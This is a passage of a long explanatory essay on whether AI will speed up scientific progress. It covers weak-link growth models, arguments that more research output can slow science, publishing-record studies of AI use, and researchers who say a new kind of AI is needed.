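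Their model assumes that judgement will stay hard for AI over roughly ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will acquire it. If it does, the human stages will no longer limit the pace, though the physical ones still will.

### What past automation suggests about AI

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti extend the weak-link argument from research to the whole economy. The paper is still changing, and the numbers below come from the draft of 29 March 2026 unless the text names another.

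Jones and Tonetti use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of θ. It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 is a σ of 0.5. They set σ at 0.3, which makes the weak-link effect considerably stronger than in Benjamin Jones's example. They rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the value for individual tasks must be lower still.

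They also point to what firms pay for computing. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough of it to raise its share of national income. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, because firms had decades to reorganise around cheap computers.

No statistics exist on what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed about a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres or managing a factory, and estimated how automated each one was at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of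 the tasks that people still did.

Combined with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, because the tasks still done by people would have held everything back.

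This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their draft of 15 January, Jones and Tonetti called the estimate the key "weak link" in their results and promised to improve it.

### Free software and free thinking

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. If those tasks account for a share s of total spending, and the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by the factor

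(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise income by about 2% if σ is 0.5, or by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. People would use much more software, but they would soon run short of the other things that make software useful.

Next they suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, income rises by about 19% (the March draft rounds this down to 18%). The same calculation gave a 50% rise in the January draft, with σ at 0.5, and with σ at 0.75 income would more than triple. No one knows σ nearly well enough to be confident in any of these figures.

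The 19% is also low because the formula holds all other tasks constant, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing new after AI replaces them. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, income would rise by nearly 80%. Retraining a third of the economy would take many years, so 19% is closer to the immediate effect and 80% to the eventual one. Both figures measure a rise in the level of income, not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

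An older estimate, made by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, was far lower. He calculated that AI would add at most 0.55% to total factor productivity and 0.90% to national income over ten years. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest because, as Agrawal and colleagues note, he deliberately left out any change to how science is done, which he thought unlikely within a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data that same year and, even without counting such a change, estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's less than 0.1.

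### Two simulated futures

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti model automation that leads to further automation. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, some of which pays for more research, and that research produces more ideas. Weak links slow each round of this cycle.

In one simulation, AI continues the past trend of automation, and machines in private business improve at their historical rate. Income growth rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, and becomes explosive, with income reaching infinity around 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that growth would become fast enough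 for limits missing from the model, such as land and natural resources, to slow it.

| Version (2026) | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | Income 19% above trend in 2060 | Not simulated |
| March draft | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Charles Jones's slides, May | Income 15% above trend in 2060 | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |

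The forecasts for the next few decades are fairly stable from version to version, unlike the distant ones, which depend on a feedback exponent that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. In the January version, Φ was 1.40 in the first simulation, which implied an explosion in roughly 178 years. In the March version it was 0.95, which implies that growth never explodes but very slowly approaches 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, growth would approach 9%. No one can measure past automation accurately enough to tell these values apart.

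*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that AI may bring explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years, which would leave time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI itself. But a month later, the computer-industry simulation put the delay at only a few decades.

### Whether history is a good guide

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster growth. It forecasts at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest case, because it expects general-purpose robots as capable as a typical worker around the end of this decade. On this view, σ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak link. The post adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that can learn almost any task.

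In the model, growth does explode if machines can do everything. The steady 2% growth of the past 150 years doesn't rule this out, because electricity and computers could never do everything. But if people always have to do even 5% of necessary tasks, AI brings a large one-time gain, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The Bayesian Investor post predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

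Charles Jones gives two examples of how long the last tasks can take to automate. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later they are still spreading. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Both examples involve AI built for one job, so they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many jobs.

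In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Coey (2026) argues that little in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. It also assigns each task to either a machine or a person, although in practice AI often makes a person faster at the task that is slowing progress. Coey also doubts that the equation for producing ideas would keep its old parameters once AI helps scientists to find and combine earlier work. In a small test of this in the January draft, a one-time gain of 25% in research productivity left income 22% above trend after twenty years, instead of 4%.

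Coey also suggests that inventors will work on the weak links, because that is where the money is. They surely will, but they had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and growth stayed at 2%, so the historical record already reflects that effort. Leaving out digital workers and AI that improves itself weakens the forecast more, because the record includes neither.

Scientists might also reorganise research around whatever becomes cheap. If thinking costs almost nothing, they can choose problems that need little laboratory work. Benjamin Jones's estimate of θ may miss this, since it comes from differences among people working with existing methods. He acknowledges in a footnote that the study varied people and not machines. A team with a mediocre statistician does not redesign its whole field in response, and differences between researchers are weak evidence of what happens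 when an input becomes a thousand times cheaper.

A small error in θ would change these estimates greatly. If θ were −0.5 instead of −1, automating 90% of human research tasks would allow a 3,375-fold speed-up, not 225-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about 30% of those tasks instead of just over half. Benjamin Jones proposes to measure θ directly by dividing a research job into tasks, varying how well people or AI perform each one, and recording how the result changes. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, provides part of the groundwork by breaking the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

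## The case that more research output is not more progress

In a weak-link model, the worst that can happen from speeding up one task is that the whole project gets no faster. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that speeding up the wrong tasks could make science slower. They criticize AI companies and science funders for what they compare to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up the traffic.

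Their worry about science is part of a broader view, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects, but only as fast as people and institutions learned to use them. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They accept that the technology is powerful, and Narayanan says "We're not AI skeptics" in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. But they think many things have to go right before a gain in capability benefits anyone.

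### Five hundred times as many papers

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Between 2000 and 2021, the seven largest funders of research and development, led by the United States and China, quadrupled their spending. Yet by the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor collect, progress stayed flat or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The prizes are also going to older work. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50% had. The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough gauge of how many ideas scientists are working on, stopped growing in the early 2000s. "Disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without also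 citing the earlier work they built on, have become a smaller share of all papers, though their number has stayed about the same.

Each measure has problems. The disruption score ranks AlphaFold as not disruptive, and scores may have fallen only because citation habits changed. Nobel committees honour a few people a year, so a growing queue of worthy discoveries would also lengthen the wait between discovery and prize. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, but growth stayed steady during that fall. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that progress has clearly slowed relative to what people put into it, but that it is less clear whether total progress has slowed.

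The cause of the slowdown is also disputed. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, a growing research workforce would produce the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up, each with its own easy discoveries. But research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, which includes the new fields. They prefer the explanation that science is badly organised, and in particular that it produces too many papers. The historical record fits both explanations. A large increase in AI research effort would help if ideas are hard to find, but would do harm if scientists already have more papers than they can handle.

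### How more output could slow science

A scientist can read only so many papers a year. As the number of papers grows, readers rely more on those that are already widely cited, and fewer of them notice new ideas. Universities make this worse by hiring and promoting people for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects. In biomedicine, for example, researchers run too many experiments on molecules already known to be important. The number of authors has grown even faster than the number of papers, so most of the increase in papers so far has come from there being more scientists. AI would now let each scientist write more, and it can also produce papers in bulk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, which will take years to sort through, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*.

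Narayanan and Kapoor's next concern is faulty software and statistics. Most uses of AI in research involve writing code, which peer reviewers don't normally examine and often can't get. Of 1,800 biomedical papers that promised to share their data and code, 93% never did. Companies fix bugs because they would otherwise lose customers, but a wrong result in a journal can go uncorrected for years. A 2016 study found errors caused by Excel in one in five genetics papers, partly because the program turns the name of the gene Septin 2 into the date 2 September. Mistakes in machine learning can be subtler, such as testing a model on data it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors from machine learning. Another review, of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI, found no clinically useful tools.

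A bad theory can also survive because it predicts well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe corrected their errors by adding epicycles, small circles on top of each planet's main path. Their predictions became about as accurate as those of the rival theory, which won because it was far simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a similar experiment in which a neural network trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity. Flexible models can also hide evidence that a theory is wrong. Newton's law could not be adjusted to fit Mercury's actual path, so astronomers noticed that the planet strays slightly from its predicted one, whereas a flexible enough model would have fitted the discrepancy. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* adds the example of radio. James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied waves that nobody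 had detected, but a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without ever suggesting a new kind of wave.

The last mechanism is a loss of human understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved the main theorems in a branch of geometry called foliations, in papers that others found hard to follow. Graduate students then avoided the subject because the famous results had already been proved, and within years few people understood it as well as specialists once had. AI could cause the same loss in many fields at once. After Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code, Terence Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. The loss may not be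 permanent. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician of 45 years' standing blames a culture that gives more prestige to proofs than to understanding them. Mathematicians could change that culture by rewarding people for explaining what AI has proved.

### What publishing records show

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the study is mainly about older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37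 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to map each paper to a point, placing papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers crowd around a popular result without building on each other's work. Scientists used AI most where data was already plentiful.

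Hao and colleagues conclude that AI is narrowing science as a whole, but their comparison does not establish this. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI, and the rest could have come to cover a wider range of topics over the same period. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, so the analysis may place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

The threefold gap in output is weak evidence too. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one paper that uses AI, so prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, 31% of scientists with fifty papers would count as users, but only 4% of those with five. Users would then look far more productive even if AI did nothing for them. The gap persists among scientists with similar early careers, but comparing them removes only some of this bias, probably not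 all.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot use in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT to learn which words it favours, then counted each author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed the pattern. Authors who adopted a chatbot went on to post more papers than similar authors who had not: 36% more on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The increase was as high as 89% for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably gained most from help with English.

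More complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper. Preprints with more complex writing were still more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference. Editors can therefore no longer use polished prose to guess how much care went into the research, at a time when they have more papers to sort. These results don't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

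On breadth, Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite of what Hao and colleagues found. Adopters cited more books, and newer and less famous papers. Readers changed in the same way after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. People who came to arXiv from Bing opened books there 26% more often than people who came from Google. Both findings can be right, because Hao and colleagues studied the subjects of papers that use AI as a method, while Kusumegi and colleagues studied what scientists read when a chatbot helps them look.

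Neither study can establish that AI caused the extra papers. Scientists who take up a new tool may be more ambitious or better funded. Kusumegi and colleagues compare the same authors before and after adoption, which removes lasting differences between them, but a scientist has more reason to try a chatbot when they have several papers to finish. The recorded date of adoption is also always the date of a paper. The Bing comparison is stronger because Microsoft chose the timing, though some people may have switched to Bing for the chatbot. None of these numbers measures whether scientists learned more. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews this literature and calls the net effect of AI on scientific creativity "theoretically ambiguous".

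### From a result to its use

Even a sound discovery does nothing for people outside science until somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI methods to their full effect into four stages: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which whole organisations change how they work. They expect adaptation to be the slowest. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan used factories to explain why. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through belts and gears, and owners who merely replaced the engine with electric power gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, which let factories arrange their machines along an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan says adaptation has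 not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

Until then, many people can use a technology with little effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that shares the essay's title, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That amount of use would raise labour productivity by less than 1%. The figures are early and use has grown since, but the important point is that people can try a tool without reorganising their work around it.

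Medicine shows the delay most clearly. An AI model might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but the developer then has to test its safety in a small group of people, look for an effect in a larger one, and compare it with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review the results, doctors have to prescribe the drug, and somebody has to pay for it. If AI proposed ten times as many drugs that were no better than today's, testing them would take ten times as many patients, and most of the drugs would fail. Amodei expects AI to find better drugs, which would need smaller trials. But Narayanan's slides cite medical research as an example of work held back by missing knowledge, and a more capable model cannot deduce facts about the body that nobody has measured.

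Governments cannot shorten the biological part of this delay, but they can change how long approval takes. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that safety rules, such as the FDA's, will keep the spread of AI slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which expects much faster change, counters that a hugely influential website had just released an untested update of its AI, which called itself "MechaHitler" and behaved erratically for hours. That is a fair point about chatbots, but companies cannot release untested drugs. Research is more like the chatbot case, because scientists don't need a regulator's permission to use AI in an analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they worry about science because it is adopting AI quickly while its quality control is slow.

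*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI isn't continuous with past technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. Narayanan has moved somewhat towards this view. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applied the thesis even to AI that improves itself. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave self-improvement as an example of such a break. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

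### AI as reader and checker

AI could also relieve some of the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Papers crowd each other out because people read slowly, but a model can go through a field's entire output and pick out a good idea by an unknown author. The reading habits that Kusumegi and colleagues found suggest that chatbots already help a little with this. AI can also rerun published analyses and search for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that search for mistakes, Black Spatula and YesNoError, and have built tests for agents that reproduce published results. But they doubt whether anyone will use such tools much while journals and funders reward new papers more than corrections.

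Some evidence also suggests that AI finds faults more easily than it fixes them. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents' AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, though they graded more gently. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The AI's two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

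A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes the AI of July 2025, while the people who predict a century of progress in a decade mean far more capable AI. This is a good reply to the argument about errors, since better AI should make fewer errors and catch more of them, but not to the argument about understanding, because people may understand less of what AI does as it improves.

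In mathematics, a program called Lean can already check proofs without depending on a reviewer's time or taste. It verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so mathematicians can trust a result before anyone has read it. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does and matches the version people read. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result differs from the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. By mid-October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 papers and revised 14. That is a small share, about 2%, but mathematicians had only just begun to read the papers.

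More output is most likely to mean more knowledge where a computer or a quick experiment can check the answer, as in mathematics, software and much of chemistry. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that in weather forecasting or making new materials, a result that works may matter more than an explanation. In pure mathematics the explanation is the purpose, so their argument about understanding is strongest there, even though their argument about errors is weakest. Their argument about errors is stronger in psychology, epidemiology and much of biomedicine, where data is noisy and a paper's success depends on persuading a few reviewers. In medicine, it can take years to expose a false result or to get a true one to patients.

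## The case that a new kind of AI is needed, and why its arrival is hard to date

MacAskill and Moorhouse's timeline starts when AI can do as much research as all human scientists combined. Several prominent AI researchers doubt that today's kind of AI will ever reach that point, though few of them deny that it is useful or that machines will one day do research on their own. They think current AI lacks some ability that research needs, and that someone has to invent a different kind of system to supply it. If they are right, the start of the timeline depends on an invention, which is much harder to forecast than growth in computing power.

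### What today's models may lack

The strongest version of the argument is consistent with everything AI has achieved so far. A scientist who joins a project knows little about it at first and improves over months by learning from failed experiments and finding out which results to trust. A language model's weights, the connection strengths that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once developers release it. The model can keep notes and reread them, which works well for remembering facts but poorly for acquiring a skill.

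Developers can retrain the model, but for a new research question they have few examples and no quick way to score the model's attempts. So models would keep improving where people already know what a good answer looks like, but much less on new research questions. The supply of examples is also finite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that developers will use up the good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032.

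Research can be fully automated only if AI can do every necessary task, so the critics need to be right about only one missing ability to rule that out. But a missing ability would not rule out a large speedup. By Benjamin Jones's numbers, research could go ten times faster once AI does slightly more than half of what researchers now do, provided it does that part extremely well. An AI that never learns on the job might manage this, but it could not replace researchers altogether, which the century-in-a-decade calculation requires.

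Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists continual learning, modelling the world, decision-making and forming new concepts as weaknesses of current systems. Researchers have not agreed on whether better versions of existing designs can fix these weaknesses, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of Genewein's essay. The critics also disagree about which weakness matters most.

### Predicting the world in the abstract

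According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the effects of actions the system might take.

A system could learn this from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but most pixels are either irrelevant or impossible to predict, like the leaves of a tree in the wind. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. A network called an encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers, s, and the scene a moment later into another list, s′. A second network, the predictor P, guesses the later list from the earlier one and the action taken, a. Training reduces the gap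 between the guess and the truth:

error = ‖P(s, a) − s′‖²

Because the encoder is trained too, it can learn to leave out details that nobody could have predicted. But it could also bring the error to zero by turning every scene into the same list, which would carry no information about the scene, so designers have to force the lists to differ from one scene to another. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions, and begins carrying out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

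Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only about 62 hours of robot data. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and completed 65% to 80% of tasks that required it to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). Needing so little robot data is impressive. But even under controlled conditions, the arms failed at least one time in five at something a small child can do, and running an experiment is much harder than picking up a cup.

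Longer plans are harder because small errors in each prediction add up. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues proposed a hierarchy, H-JEPA, whose upper levels predict further ahead in less detail. The states that the top level predicts on the way to the final goal become sub-goals for the level below. Preprints from LeCun's circle in late May had given a mathematical argument for JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle, as Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes.

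Supporters of world models also disagree over whether the models should predict pixels. LeCun called this a false problem in a lecture reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a different approach, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November. PAN 2 predicts in an internal space, as JEPA does, but then turns the prediction back into video so that people can compare it with what really happens. This is a sensible precaution, because a model tested only against its own summaries can be wrong about things the summaries leave out.

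LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI, which raised $1.03 billion less than three months after its founding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat has since said AMI is still in the research stage, without giving product plans or dates.

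### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem with current models is when they learn. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about Oak Lab, the company the two founded, Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed want to build agents that never stop learning from what happens to them. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data generated by other AI models "a big mistake".

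Ordinary neural networks are bad at learning continually. When they learn something new, they tend to overwrite what they knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They also gradually lose the ability to learn. In experiments that Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024, networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence ended up learning new ones little better than a far simpler model would. Networks kept learning when the team used a method called continual backpropagation. It repeatedly finds the units that contribute least and resets a few of them to random values, which gives the network fresh material to learn with.

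Sutton now says the ideas behind the algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they mainly tested whether a network could still learn new things, and resetting units doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a system as large and general as a leading language model.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, has the more dramatic evidence. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than any person. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the same methods and was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. But AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules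 of chess are a perfect simulator and every game has a clear result. Biology has no perfect simulator and no equally clear results, and it never will if the big world hypothesis is right.

### Generalisation, symbols and the brain

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and computation will still help, but that the field has returned to an age of research because the next fundamental improvement needs new ideas.

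Sutskever has not said what his idea is. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), published no results in its first two years, although investors hinted in August 2026 that its first model was close, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reports. SSI was by then valued at $32 billion, which reflects investors' opinion of Sutskever but is very little evidence about his method.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need the variables and explicit rules of symbolic AI. In one of his early examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so when the network gets an odd number, it copies every digit correctly except the last, which it turns into 0. A person would have grasped the rule "output equals input", which works for any number. Marcus wants hybrid systems in which a neural network recognises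 patterns and a symbolic part applies rules exactly.

Others have built the most successful hybrids. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) used a language model to suggest extra lines and points for a geometry problem, and a symbolic program to deduce what followed. Today's AI systems for mathematics write proofs that the program Lean checks, and coding agents test their programs by running them. Marcus can fairly say that symbols turned out to be necessary, though his opponents can reply that developers just gave ordinary neural networks tools, which the current paradigm already includes.

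Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects the next kind of AI to resemble the brain. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models get much of their ability from imitating people, whereas human brains developed language and science with no one to imitate. He describes the brain's method as model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic. The brain constantly updates a model of the world, one part proposes a thought or plan, another estimates how rewarding it will be, and evolutionarily older regions supply the actual rewards. Byrnes studies how to make such a system safe and has not built one. The human brain proves that an efficient general learner is possible, but it does not show that anyone is close to finding its algorithm.

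### Predictions that failed

Critics of neural networks have often been wrong about specific limits. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Models could answer such questions within about a year. Text contains much more everyday knowledge than LeCun assumed, but it may still be a poor way to learn physical skills.

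LeCun also argued that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer is right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic has since used Claude to cut to 76,000. By LeCun's formula, even with one error per million lines, the original proof would have had about a 1 in 36 million chance of being entirely correct. The proof was possible because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. This counts against LeCun's argument and partly in favour of Marcus's.

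Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Later that year he listed things AI would be unable to do in 2029, including turning ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The prediction about proofs has all but failed already, though the one about cooking has held up better. Many researchers without a rival theory to defend were also too cautious. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

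These failures are a reason to hesitate before naming a task that current AI will never do. But nearly all of them concern text, code or mathematics, where a model has plenty of examples or quick feedback, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI can learn on the job or judge which research directions will succeed. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a training run costs $10 billion or more. The critics would lose most of their case if the resulting models did well on tasks unlike any they had trained on, but their case would be much stronger if the models improved only at familiar kinds of task.

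### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers and students for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were based mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

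The question was only about scaling up "current AI approaches", so someone who expects a few improvements to today's methods to be enough could honestly answer "unlikely". The result therefore shows that most respondents doubted that scaling alone would achieve AGI, which is a much weaker view than believing that AI needs a new paradigm. "Current AI approaches" also covers more than language models, though the result is often taken as a verdict on them, as in The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

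Respondents were also asked how much of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 61.8% said at least half. Only slightly more than half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, probably those who cared most about the subject. It would also be hard to judge now whether their answer is right. When an AI writes a proof and a checker verifies it, both are essential, and there is no obvious way to say what percentage of the reasoning is symbolic.

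The report's 24 panel members worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were new. According to The Decoder, they found that AI was weak at long-term planning and continual learning, and lacked a structured memory of past events, among other weaknesses. Models have since become much better at long tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons, but continual learning remains a problem that several companies exist to solve.

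### Why nobody can date a breakthrough

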